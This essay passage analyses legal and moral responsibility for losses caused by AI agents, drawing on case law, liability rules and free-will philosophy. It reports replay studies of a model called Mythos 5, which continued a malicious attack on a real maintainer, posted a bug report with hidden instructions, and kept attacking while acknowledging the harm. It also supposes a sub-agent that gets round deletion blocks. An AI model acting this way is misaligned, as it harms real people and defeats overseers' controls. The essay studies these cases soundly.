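When a long task produces more history than a model can process at once, a summary routinely replaces the earlier part. For this test, the researchers took the summary from the moment before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They made up to 16 edits to it, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider or that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access generated the responses to its commands. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of editing,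 from no edits to 16. A model that resumes from a summary is in much the same position as a sub-agent reading its parent's message, because the text is its only source of information about the earlier work.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, both with no edits and with all 16. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. Information about who the maintainer was therefore had no visible effect, though with 25 runs the true rate of continuing could still be about nine in ten, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. An explicit prohibition had a large effect. When the researchers also added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, which called the accounts real and out of scope, the model continued in 3 of 25 replays.

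These results count against the simplest version of the explanation, that Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known the facts. The researchers also asked the model about the maintainer. With about four or more edits, it usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person, yet it attacked as often as before. The further it got into an attack, the more often it said the maintainer was simulated, although most of the evidence it met suggested the maintainer was real. Asking an agent why it did something is therefore a poor substitute for a replay.

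The replays do not rule out other causes. The researchers had replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones in every summary, including the one with no further edits, so the results do not show how much the original wording contributed. The summary was taken after Mythos 5 had posted a bug report containing hidden instructions, so the replays provide more evidence about why the model persisted than about why it started. They also do not show that a prohibition in AISI's original task would have prevented the incident, because the researchers put theirs in the summary, much later.

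Changing the model also made a difference, as Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack when put in the same position. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because Opus 5.5 more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the main replay results because it so often recognised the simulation. Replays rely on the assumption that an agent behaves as it would have done on the day, which is less safe for models that can tell when they are in a replay.

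### Finding the step at fault automatically

Replays take time and computing power, so developers would like software that can read a log and identify the agent responsible for a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this called Who&When, which has 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and the step responsible for each failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before they conferred. The best automated accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

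Scores have risen considerably since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) appears to report the highest on the full benchmark, at 72.3% for identifying the agent and 52.7% for the step. Its method links each step to the earlier steps whose output it used, then traces errors along those links. The method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found the right step in 50% of failures from automatically generated teams, but in only 33% of those from a carefully hand-built one. In *CatchBench* (2026), current frontier models read failed runs without any special method and missed the decisive step about half the time.

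Deng and colleagues do much better on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, identifying the responsible agent in 85.4% of a sample of text-based failures and the responsible step in 80.3%. According to *ReCast* (2026), each failure was created by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. This gives a more reliable label than an expert's opinion, but it probably also makes the task easier, since the rest of the run was good enough to succeed.

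In the original benchmark, Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success, and they choose the earliest if several qualify. Their hypothetical correction also adjusts the later steps "to ensure correctness". In the storage case, this would tend to select the parent's vague instruction over the sub-agent's deletion, even if the sub-agent would have ignored a better instruction. Liao and colleagues instead let the later steps follow from the correction, which is closer to a but-for test, but their method has a language model judge the outcome without rerunning anything. The experts who labelled Who&When also relied on judgement, so a score of 52.7% measures agreement with their untested views of what would have happened.

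Choosing the earliest mistake is a convention that may not be useful to a developer. *ReplayRCA* instead credits a diagnosis if acting on it fixes the run, even if it doesn't identify the earliest cause. In the storage case, the most reliable fix might be a check just before deletion, even though the trouble began with the parent's message.

### When proof is out of reach

Someone harmed by the loss will usually have no logs and no means of running a replay. Suppose a patient's cancer goes untreated because the doctor had no earlier scan to compare. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and eases the burden of proof for people in this position. (It compensates only individuals, so the clinic itself could not use it.)

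Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and courts must protect trade secrets. They can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters if it consists of millions of lines of agent logs.

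Under Article 10, the claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but can rely on several presumptions:

- The court presumes a *defect* if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
- It presumes a *causal link* if the claimant has established a defect and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it.
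- It presumes *either or both* if the claimant, even after disclosure, faces excessive difficulty in proving them, particularly because of technical complexity, and shows that they are likely.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The Directive's preamble gives an example of excessive difficulty, in which the claimant could prove the causal link only by explaining how an AI system works internally. A weakness of Article 9 is that it covers only evidence the defendant has. A firm that never logged its agents' hand-offs has nothing to disclose and may still be complying. The presumption for excessive difficulty may help the patient, but a firm could still conclude that keeping fewer records is safer.

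English courts have relaxed the proof of causation more narrowly. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a Scottish appeal that English courts follow, a worker developed lung disease from silica dust, and his employer was at fault for only some of the dust. The House of Lords held the employer liable because that portion had made a material contribution to the disease, meaning more than a trivial one. This rule suits harm that builds up from several sources. It would fit a server that fails under the combined load of many sub-agents better than a folder that one sub-agent deletes in a single step.

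The Lords went further in *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), where several employers had negligently exposed workers to asbestos and scientists could not establish whose fibres had caused their cancer. The Lords held that it was enough for each employer to have materially increased the risk. A similar difficulty would arise if either of two identical sub-agents from different suppliers could have deleted the scans and no log showed which one did. But the courts treat *Fairchild* as an exception and have largely limited it to asbestos cases. In *Wilsher v Essex* (1988), where a hospital's error was one of several quite different possible causes of a baby's blindness, the Lords refused to infer causation from the added risk alone.

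Replay evidence would also face an objection raised in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), another asbestos case. The Supreme Court discussed whether a claimant can prove causation by showing that the defendant more than doubled the risk, the same threshold as in the replay example. Several judges were reluctant to let statistics about a group settle what had happened to one person. A hundred replays of the storage agent also produce statistics about a group of runs, so a claimant would want the log of the original run as well.

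## When a later decision-maker breaks the chain

A claimant who proves that an agent's act was a factual cause of a loss may still fail if someone else made a decision between the act and the harm. Lawyers call such a decision an intervening act and say that it breaks the chain of causation. The earlier act still passes the but-for test, but the earlier actor is no longer responsible for the result. Courts developed this rule for human interveners. In the storage case, AI systems made most of the decisions between a person and the lost scans, and it is not obvious whether those decisions count as intervening acts.

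### The syringe and the unlocked tap

The best-known version of the rule comes from *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They held that a later person's "free, deliberate, and informed" act normally ends the earlier person's causal responsibility, unless the two are acting together. In one of their examples, a man throws a lit cigarette into some bracken and sets it on fire. If a breeze spreads the flames and the forest burns down, he caused the forest fire. But if the flames are about to go out and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger caused it, even though the forest would not have burned without the cigarette.

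The leading English case is *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). Simon Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter, but the House of Lords quashed the conviction. The Lords held that a supplier is never guilty of manslaughter when a fully informed and responsible adult takes the drug himself and dies, though Kennedy was still guilty of supplying it.

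Lord Bingham's explanation, which the Court of Appeal set out at length in *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026), starts from the law's assumption that people have free will. Adults of sound mind who know what they are doing make their own decisions, so nobody else causes them to act as they do. Bingham quoted the criminal lawyer Glanville Williams, who accepted that urging someone to do something may make them much more likely to do it, but denied that it causes them to act in the way that putting a kettle on the stove causes the water to boil.

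Nine years before *Kennedy*, the same court, the House of Lords, had treated a later actor very differently in *Empress Car Company (Abertillery) Ltd v National Rivers Authority* (1998). The company kept a tank of diesel in a yard that drained into a river. It had bypassed the tank's protective wall by running a pipe to a drum outside it, and the tap had no lock. In March 1995 somebody opened the tap, and the whole tank emptied into the river. Nobody established who did it, but it may well have been sabotage, since the company had local opponents and a public inquiry into a disputed footpath was due the next day.

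The Lords upheld the company's conviction for causing the pollution. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that the company must have done something, but that its act need not have been the immediate cause of the escape. Under *Empress Car*, a stranger's interference is a defence to this offence only if it is really exceptional.

Hoffmann argued that we cannot sensibly say what caused an event without knowing the purpose of the rule under which the question arises. He imagined a man whose radio is stolen after he leaves it in his car overnight. A court trying the thief would say that the thief caused the loss, but the man's wife, if this is the third theft in a year, might well say that her husband did. The pollution statute exists to make people who keep dangerous liquids contain them, so it would be odd to excuse them whenever a vandal released the liquid. Horder (2024), in *Control over land and criminal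 pollution*, argues that the company's responsibility is easier to analyse in terms of control than causation.

The idea behind *Empress* applies beyond pollution, although the Lords said in *Kennedy* that the case had laid down no general rules of causation. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out and left the front door unlocked, and a thief walked in and stole some jewellery. The Court of Appeal held the decorator liable, even though the thief acted freely and deliberately, because keeping thieves out was the reason for locking the door. Similarly, a company that undertakes to keep a clinic's scans but leaves the storage account open to anyone can hardly argue that an intruder's choice to delete the files broke the chain of causation.

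### How much a person must know

A long dispute over one murder conviction has recently tested what "informed" means. Benjamin Field pretended to love a retired teacher, Peter Farquhar, persuaded him to change his will, and secretly drugged him for months. In October 2015 Farquhar died after drinking strong whisky and taking a sedative. The trial judge told the jury that Field could still have caused the death even if Farquhar drank willingly, unless Farquhar knew that Field meant the drink to kill him. The jury convicted Field of murder.

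The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in 2021. It compared Farquhar to a weak swimmer who enters the water because a friend has promised to rescue him, not knowing the friend means to let him drown. In April 2026 a different panel of the same court quashed the conviction. Farquhar knew he was drinking whisky, which he often did, and there was no evidence that he drank it because he was counting on Field's help. The Supreme Court unanimously agreed in December 2026. It held that a supplier's secret wish that a drink or drug will kill does not by itself make the other person's decision uninformed, according to Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case*.

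In the April judgment, however, the judges accepted that if Field had slipped Farquhar the sedative, Farquhar's decision to drink would not have been fully informed, because the whisky was much more dangerous than he knew. So to make a fully informed decision, a person needs to know roughly what he is doing, but not what the supplier hopes will happen. Someone who runs a script with an undiscovered bug is closer to a man who doesn't know his whisky contains a sedative than to one whose companion wishes him dead.

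### Children, hostages and innocent agents

The rule has exceptions for interveners who are very young or otherwise not fully responsible, who act under duress or necessity, or who have been deceived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds two conditions that are important for delegated work. The later person must have intended the harm or at least been reckless about it, as negligence is not enough, and must have acted independently of any motive the earlier person supplied.

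*R v Pagett* (1983) shows how coercion affects the chain of causation. An armed man held a teenage girl in front of him while he shot at police officers, who fired back in the dark and killed her. The officers meant to shoot, but they did so to defend themselves and do their duty, so the Court of Appeal held that the gunman had caused her death.

When an intermediary is not responsible, criminal lawyers call him an innocent agent and treat the person who used him as having committed the crime himself. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the child's nurse a bottle of laudanum, an opiate, and told her it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby didn't need it and left the bottle on the mantelpiece. The nurse's five-year-old son later gave the baby a dose, and the baby died. The judges upheld the mother's conviction for murder, even though she hadn't planned for the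 boy to give the poison.

The intermediary's knowledge can change the result. In *R v Latif* (1996), a smuggler in Pakistan handed heroin to an informer, and British customs officers brought it to England. The Lords cited Hart and Honoré and held that because the officers knew what they were carrying, the smuggler had not imported the drug and was guilty only of an attempt. If an airline had carried the parcel believing it held clothes, he would have imported the heroin through an innocent agent.

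An AI agent can serve as an innocent agent when a person uses it to commit a crime. If the engineer wanted to destroy the clinic's scans, and told the agent to cut the bill because he knew it would delete them, he would be as guilty as if he had deleted them by hand. A court would not even need the doctrine of innocent agency, since it could treat the agent like any other instrument. But the doctrine only attributes the agent's act to someone who already has a guilty mind. In the actual storage case, nobody meant to destroy anything, so nobody can be prosecuted under it.

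### The rule applied to the storage case

In the buggy script variant, nobody decides anything after the agent schedules the script, so there is no intervening act between the agent and the loss. The agent's decisions to write a script and how to write it may be an intervening act between the engineer and the loss. But even if the agent were a human contractor, misreading a blank date would be careless at worst. Carelessness does not normally break the chain, so the engineer's instruction would remain a legal cause of the loss.

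Even a human assistant who did what the sub-agent did would probably not break the chain. The sub-agent variant looks like a better defence against liability because the sub-agent opened the files, saw that they were medical images and deleted them on purpose. But the parent gave the assistant the job of freeing up storage, so the assistant's motive was not independent. The assistant was also not fully informed, since nobody had said that these were the clinic's only copies. In ordinary delegation, then, whether a sub-agent is free or responsible matters less than it first appears, because the person who starts a job usually stays in the chain whoever does it.

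In the published script variant, the later decision-maker is a real person. The stranger ran the script freely and deliberately, but did not know it would delete files with no access date and did not mean to delete the other clinic's scans. Skipping the instructions was negligent, and English courts sometimes let later negligence break the chain if it is bad enough. In *Knightley v Johns* (1982), a driver negligently caused a crash in a one-way tunnel. A police inspector forgot to close the tunnel, then sent two constables back through it against the traffic, and one was hurt. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector's mistakes, rather than the driver's, were the legal cause of that injury.

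The contents of the instructions could therefore decide the case. If they did not mention blank dates, reading them would not have helped, so the stranger's failure to read them is a poor reason to excuse whoever answers for the agent. If the first line was a warning that the script might erase old medical images, running it on a clinic's computers looks reckless. A stranger who read that warning and used the script to wipe a rival's records would be in the same position as the man with the petrol.

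The rule is awkward to apply when an agent does something its instructions forbade. Suppose the parent tells the sub-agent to leave customers' files alone, the account settings block their deletion, and the sub-agent gets round the block and deletes them. A human contractor who did this would arguably have broken the chain, and the clinic could sue the contractor. The two obvious ways to treat a sub-agent both have problems. If a court treats it as a tool, responsibility passes back through it and the parent to people who may have taken every reasonable precaution. If a court treats it as a free agent, responsibility stops at a sub-agent that cannot legally bear it, and the clinic has nobody to sue. A company could then reduce its liability by adding another layer of sub-agents.

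It can be hard to tell whether a system is "informed". In replays of its attack, Mythos 5 often said, when asked, that a real person would be harmed, and attacked anyway. If a human said that, a court would treat it as showing that he knew about the harm. It is much less certain that the model's answer reflects anything it was using when it acted.

I think treating the sub-agent as a tool is less harsh than it sounds, because a break in the chain is only one of several ways to avoid liability. Someone who took every reasonable precaution has not been negligent, and does not owe damages in negligence however short and unbroken the chain is. Tracing causation back to the engineer therefore does not by itself make the engineer blameworthy. It leaves open the other questions about the engineer, the company and the developer, such as whether they took enough care. Treating the sub-agent as a free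 agent would end the inquiry before those questions were considered.

### The UK legal statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of judges, lawyers and academics under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a Legal Statement on liability for AI harms in July 2026. It covers unintended harm under the private law of England and Wales. The statement does not bind courts, but few cases have reached them so far, and lawyers at Pinsent Masons expect it to be highly influential (*AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*).

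According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce considers a developer or deployer of an AI system unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse. It compares such a firm to a knife manufacturer, which presumably knows that some buyers will misuse its knives but is not generally liable when a criminal stabs someone, because the criminal's independent decision is likely to break the chain of causation. The AI firm could still be liable if the system was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or if the firm could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general-purpose the system, the more extreme the circumstances would need to be for these exceptions to apply.

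*You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports that the taskforce, in its statement, likens the acts of an autonomous AI to those of a child, which usually do not break the chain even when they are deliberate and voluntary. In *Haynes v Harwood* (1935), a standard example, a carter left two horses unattended in a busy street, and they bolted when a boy threw a stone at them. They injured a policeman who tried to stop them, and the carter's employer was still liable.

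The taskforce concludes that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm that an AI causes by acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable" (quoted by Pinsent Masons). Much will depend on the system's capabilities, how autonomous it is, and how closely people supervised it or should have. On this view, the storage company and the developer in the sub-agent variant could not defend themselves just by saying that the sub-agent made the decision. They would have to argue that an agent with delete rights and orders to save money could not have been expected to delete the wrong files, which would be difficult.

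That seems to me the right result, but the comparison with a child explains only part of it. Children fail to break the chain because their judgement is immature, and as they grow up, their choices count for more and the adults around them answer for less. The taskforce takes the opposite position on AI, where greater autonomy makes the developer's liability more likely. On the comparison alone, an agent that could plan and reason better than any adult would be a strong candidate for breaking the chain. It does not break it because, as Freshfields also report, an AI's autonomous acts resemble human decisions in substance but may leave nobody whom a court could hold responsible, whereas a teenager old enough to break the chain can be sued.

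The examples of the knife and the child also don't cover the stranger who ran the published script. He was a careless adult, so the developer cannot treat him like the criminal with the knife, nor can the clinic treat him like the boy with the stone. But the agent's decision to publish the script counts as an autonomous act, and carelessness by people who download free software is foreseeable. According to the Law Gazette, the statement warned that "liability gaps" could emerge where autonomous systems make decisions, but those gaps concern the difficulty of proving causation.

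### Whether choices really stop causes

The contrast between *Kennedy* and *Empress* suggests that the rule is not purely about causation. If a free choice really stopped a causal process, it would do so whichever statute the prosecutor used.

In *Causation and Responsibility* (2009), the legal philosopher Michael Moore objects that a choice could cut off the influence of everything before it only if it were uncaused, and choices have causes. Kennedy's syringe was part of why the other man injected himself when he did, and so part of why he died. Moore holds that a choice can have causes and still be free, so its freedom doesn't show that causation stopped there. On this view, the intervening-act rule is a policy about responsibility that judges have described in causal language.

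The details of the rule favour Moore. A driver who chooses to read a text message at the wheel acts as freely as one who steers into a crowd on purpose, but under the law usually only the second choice breaks the chain. Intending a harm clearly makes someone a better person to blame, but it is hard to see how it could sever a physical connection that carelessness leaves intact.

Moore's point also removes one reason for treating AI systems as a special case. If human choices also have causes, then a sub-agent is not like Williams's kettle merely because a parent's message affects it through a computation. The difference between a person and the kettle must lie in something other than being caused, such as the ability to understand reasons and answer for one's choices.

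Abrams (2023), in *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation*, defends proximate cause as a causal idea, on which some causes are nearer to a harm than others. One cause is nearer than another if the other's influence runs through it. On this view, a court should work backwards from the injury and stop when it reaches people who are enough to bear the responsibility. Kennedy would then escape responsibility because the court would reach a responsible adult before it reached him, even though his act was still a cause of the death.

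Abrams opens with the case of Christal McGee, who was driving at 107 miles per hour while using a Snapchat feature that displayed her speed when she crashed into another car and badly injured its driver, Wentworth Maynard. Maynard sued Snapchat. One Georgia court ruled that McGee's criminal driving, and her disregard of a pop-up warning, had broken the chain of causation. The state's Supreme Court sent the case back because the question was whether a prudent manufacturer would have foreseen the risk. A court following Abrams would consider McGee first, and would consider Snapchat only if it had a reason not to stop with her.

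This method suits AI intermediaries well. A court starts from the empty folder and works back to the sub-agent and then to its parent. Neither has legal personality, so neither can bear liability, and the court continues to the people behind them. It reaches roughly the taskforce's result without having to decide whether a language model has free will.

It does not settle who is responsible, however, because two influences lie behind the parent agent. The developer's training shaped how the agent handles unfamiliar folders, and the engineer's instruction set it to work on this one. Neither influence operated entirely through the other, so neither is clearly nearer to the loss. Abrams proposes separate principles for causes that combine in this way. Deciding whether someone is *enough* to absorb the responsibility also requires a view about fault and about what the victim is owed, so Abrams's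 account begins with the order of causes but needs norms to determine where to stop.

Hart and Honoré gave a reason for the rule that survives Moore's objection. In the 1985 edition of their book, they argued that holding people primarily responsible for what they do themselves, and not for what others do later, supports each person's sense of being a separate individual whose actions are his own. To say that Kennedy killed the man who took the heroin is to treat that man's last decision as something that happened to him. And if we were always held to have done what others chose to do, a shopkeeper who sold kitchen knives would share responsibility for every stabbing committed with them. Critics of the 2021 judgment in *Field*, including the criminal lawyer Andrew Simester, relied on the same principle of autonomy when they objected to making a defendant answer for acts that were not truly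 his.

Treating a person's choice as their own in this way can help someone who manipulated them avoid responsibility, even when everyone involved is human. The Court of Appeal noted that prosecutors have recently brought homicide charges where a victim of long domestic abuse took their own life. In such a case, a defendant who spent years wearing down the victim's will can argue that the final choice was the victim's own. It is hard to judge how far manipulation undermines a person's choice, and harder still when the choice is made by an agent whose dispositions someone built.

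The argument from authorship does not apply to the AI systems in the storage case. Calling the sub-agent the author of the deletion imposes nothing on it and, as far as anyone has shown, protects nothing of value to it. If AI systems one day had a standing of their own to protect, the argument would begin to apply to them, but a court would still need a way to hold them accountable before it could fairly release everyone else from responsibility.

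The shopkeeper's side of the argument looks more promising, because the engineer also has an interest in not answering for what others decide. But that interest depends on the others having lives of their own to run. Kennedy had no right to direct the man he supplied, and neither the company nor the developer can direct a stranger who downloads a script. The storage company can limit what its agent may delete, monitor it and shut it down, and the law can expect it to do so without reducing anyone's independence. The company's control is incomplete, since it cannot retrain the model. The developer can, but may never learn that one of the folders belonged to a clinic.

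## Whether making an agent makes one answerable for its acts

Simon Kennedy supplied heroin to a man who already had his own habits and reasons, and the law treated the man's decision to inject himself as his own. A developer, by contrast, trains the agent and so chooses much of what it will aim at and be able to do. A parent agent that trains a model does the same on a smaller scale. Philosophers have long argued about such makers, using invented cases in which someone designs another person's whole life. Most of them asked whether the designed person is responsible for what he does, which is a separate question from whether the designer is responsible, and answering one does not settle the other.

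### Diana and Ernie

The best-known case, from Alfred Mele's *Free Will and Luck* (2006), is set in a deterministic universe, where the state of the world at one moment and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens afterwards. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws and the present state of the universe, so she can work out which zygote (fertilised egg) would grow into a person who brings the event about. She assembles that zygote inside a woman called Mary, and it grows into Ernie. He is sane, well informed and self-controlled, and nobody ever coerces or brainwashes him. Thirty years later he thinks the matter over, judges that a certain act is best and does it, as Diana planned.

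Mele builds a short argument on this case:

1. Ernie is not free, and not morally responsible for anything, because of how his zygote came about in his deterministic universe.
2. Where freedom and responsibility are concerned, Ernie's origin does not differ significantly from that of any ordinary person in such a universe.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe is free or responsible.

The argument challenges compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible even if earlier events determine everything they do. Ernie meets all the conditions that compatibilists usually set, so if he still isn't responsible, those conditions are not enough. To support the second premise, Mele imagines another deterministic universe where the same zygote forms in the normal way and Ernie lives exactly the same life. In both universes, Ernie has no say over what produced the zygote or over the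 laws of nature, so it is hard to see why Diana's involvement should matter. Mele does not accept the conclusion himself, because he is undecided about the first premise.

Derk Pereboom reaches a similar conclusion, starting from four cases in which Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists use radio-like technology to alter Plum's brain states so that he reasons more selfishly. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason that way. In the third, strict training at home and in his community gave him the same habits before he was old enough to resist. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic universe. Pereboom expects readers to agree that the first Plum is not responsible, and to find no difference between one case and the next that could make him responsible. According to the *Precis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will,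 Agency, and Meaning in Life*, he also argues that the one kind of free will that might give us enough control does not fit our best physics. He concludes that nobody has the free will that responsibility requires, but thinks we could live well without it.

Some compatibilists reply that manipulation does make a difference. Buckareff argues in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that when scientists intervene directly in Plum's brain, he isn't exercising his agency at all in what he does next. That may answer the first Plum case, but it doesn't obviously answer the case of Ernie, whom Diana leaves alone after conception.

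Others accept that Ernie is responsible. Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed* (2011), starts with an ordinary couple, John and Mary, who conceive Ernie when their contraception fails. Whether Ernie is responsible for something he does at thirty surely doesn't depend on that failure. His responsibility would be the same if they had wanted a baby, or even if they had somehow conceived him so that he would do this very act. Replacing the couple with Diana then seems to change nothing. Readers tend to conclude that Ernie is responsible if they start with John and Mary, but that nobody is if they start with Diana. Fischer calls this a stalemate, which other arguments about compatibilism would have to break.

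Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, asks what is supposed to make Ernie unfree. If it is determinism alone, the argument assumes its conclusion. If Diana's manipulation is essential, Ernie differs from ordinary people and the second premise is false. To separate the two, Kearns imagines an Ernie who has a small chance of becoming incapacitated every few seconds but by luck never does. This Ernie's acts are not determined, but they are still the ones Diana planned, and Kearns thinks it far from obvious that he is unfree. According to Cova, in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*, ordinary people's intuitions do not support the original argument either.

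If Fischer is right, having a maker with a plan does not by itself stop something from being responsible for what it does. A developer's influence over an AI agent would therefore not excuse the agent. If the agent is not responsible, it must lack something that Ernie has.

### What Diana answers for

Fischer's argument concerns only Ernie. Even if Diana's intentions make no difference to what he deserves, they may matter a great deal to what she deserves. Suppose the act she planned was a murder, and she wanted the victim dead, knew how to bring it about and did so. Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, argues that she would be fully blameworthy for the killing, and reports that Mele also holds her responsible.

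Blomberg's main example borrows characters from the television series *The Wire*. Stringer wants Mouzone dead. In one version, he shoots at Mouzone, with an 80% chance of killing him. In the other, he tells Omar, truthfully, that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, knowing there is an 80% chance that this will lead Omar to kill Mouzone. Omar could resist the urge for revenge, but freely decides to kill. Under Hart and Honoré's rule, Omar's decision would break the causal chain, and Blomberg knows of no legal system that would convict Stringer of anything in the second version. But Blomberg argues that Stringer is morally as much to blame for the killing as if he had fired the gun.

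The argument depends on how little anyone directly controls. When Stringer shoots, he controls only the movement of his finger. The rest depends on the gun, the air and whether a bird flies into the bullet's path. We still hold him responsible for the death, because he intended and foresaw that moving his finger would cause it in roughly the way it did. When he talks to Omar, he controls only the movement of his lips, but he intends and foresees the death just as clearly. Blomberg therefore sees no reason why Stringer could be responsible for a death he causes with a gun but not for one he causes through another person.

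This assumes that people can be responsible for results that depend partly on luck. Someone who thinks we are responsible only for our choices would reject that, but would then presumably blame Stringer equally in each version for *trying* to kill Mouzone.

Omar is fully to blame as well. Both people can be fully to blame unless blame comes in a fixed amount for people to divide, an assumption Michael Zimmerman attacked in *Sharing Responsibility* (1985). If two gunmen independently fire fatal shots at the same moment, neither is less of a murderer because of the other. In *Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility* (1985), he applied the same reasoning to cases where one person's act leads to another's, and concluded that a later agent's involvement does not in itself reduce the earlier agent's responsibility. Other people are often hard to predict or control, and this can reduce an earlier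 person's responsibility, just as it can when the intervening cause is natural, such as the weather.

Suppose that in the published script variant, the script first crashes because a file is missing, and the stranger supplies the file and runs it again. Whoever answers for the script seems less responsible than if it had worked immediately. The same would be true if an automatic update had supplied the file. They are less responsible because the script as published could not do the damage by itself, and it makes no difference whether a person or a program supplied what was missing.

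One objection to Blomberg is that a free agent makes the link between cause and effect fragile. Omar might have gone home if he had seen a police car outside Mouzone's house. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias hold that a person is responsible for a result only if their behaviour was its most robust prior cause, the one that would have produced it across the widest range of circumstances. Usually that would be Omar's behaviour. Blomberg answers that Diana is plainly responsible because she *knew* her plan would work, even though the plan is extremely fragile and works only if the rest of the universe is exactly as she thinks. Robustness matters mainly because it makes results easier to foresee. An agent trained to follow instructions should often be easier to predict than Omar.

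Another objection is that the law must have some reason for its rule. Blomberg compares a version in which Stringer lies and frames Mouzone for the murder. In that case, many people would blame Stringer for the killing, and a German court could convict him as a "perpetrator behind the perpetrator". But his aim and foresight may be the same when he tells the truth. Blomberg allows that the rule might still be good legal policy, because a court can seldom establish how much someone like Stringer foresaw.

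A later agent can act worse than an earlier one without reducing the earlier one's responsibility. *Accountability and Intervening Agency* (Bazargan-Forward, 2016) describes a builder who carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer and a vandal who takes it for a joyride and wrecks some property. The vandal wrongs the owners, and she also wrongs the builder by turning his mistake into a contribution to damage he never wanted and may have to pay for. The builder is still accountable to the owners.

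A developer does not necessarily reduce its own blame by saying that its model made the decision. If the model is only a tool, there is nobody else to blame for what it did. If the model is an agent, it may deserve blame too, but that need not make the developer less to blame.

### Makers who intend, foresee or merely risk the harm

Whether a maker deserves any blame depends on the same conditions as for anyone else. Of the two usual ones, control and knowledge, the second has received less attention, as Timpe (2018) notes. Blomberg gives a longer list. A person is responsible for an act if she:

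- controls it directly and does it freely;
- is aware of what she is doing;
- is aware of its moral significance;
- can feel and understand moral emotions such as guilt and indignation; and
- acts on values that did not come from manipulation that bypassed her reasoning.

Blomberg's conditions for blameworthiness also include doing something wrong in a way that shows ill will or a lack of concern for others. Blomberg claims that the conditions are sufficient together, not that each is necessary. A negligent person, for example, may be unaware of the danger and still deserve blame because she should have noticed it.

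An engineer who gives the storage agent its task because he wants the scans gone, knowing the agent will delete them, is like Stringer and fully to blame. A second engineer has nothing against the clinic but knows the agent will probably delete the scans, and starts it anyway because he cares more about the bill. He doesn't intend the loss, but his indifference to it is itself a fault. Bazargan-Forward describes a similar case in which someone lends a friend a car knowing that she will use it in an illegal street race, and she injures a pedestrian. The lender bears some responsibility for the injury even though neither of them wanted it.

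The engineer in the original storage case never thought about scans. If he is to blame, it is for negligence, and Blomberg thinks negligence makes a person less than fully blameworthy for what someone else then does. He cites Holly Smith's example of a doctor who fails to tell a colleague that a standard treatment harms premature babies. The colleague uses it and a baby suffers. Blomberg considers the doctor blameworthy for the colleague's use of the treatment as well as for the harm. An engineer who knew that some folders belonged to customers and didn't tell the agent would be in much the same position.

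Each maker is responsible only for what his own attitude contributed. If Omar kills Mouzone with a brutality that Stringer had no reason to expect, Stringer isn't to blame for the brutality. Likewise, if the sub-agent posted the scans on a public website before deleting them, an engineer who had carelessly risked a deletion would not automatically be to blame for the breach of privacy.

The engineer also gave the agent an order, whereas Stringer never gave Omar one. Bazargan-Forward holds that authority matters in its own right, so a person who directs another can be accountable for the wrongful purpose of what the other does. Blomberg (2024), in *Authority-Based Accountability is Causally Extended Accountability*, argues that this is just responsibility passing along a causal chain. The dispute may not matter much in the storage case, because the purpose the engineer set, a smaller bill,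 was innocent.

### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

Nobody at the storage company could have stopped the deletion at two in the morning, because nobody knew it was happening. The usual way to blame someone in such a position is *tracing*, which bases blame for a later event on an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he hits a pedestrian, but we blame him because he chose to drink when he could foresee the danger. At the storage company, the earlier choice might be giving an agent delete rights over files that had no backup.

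Blomberg argues that the drunk driver is less to blame than a murderer only because he was reckless, not because his blame is inherited in this way. If he had got drunk *in order to* lose control and run people over, he would be fully to blame for their deaths.

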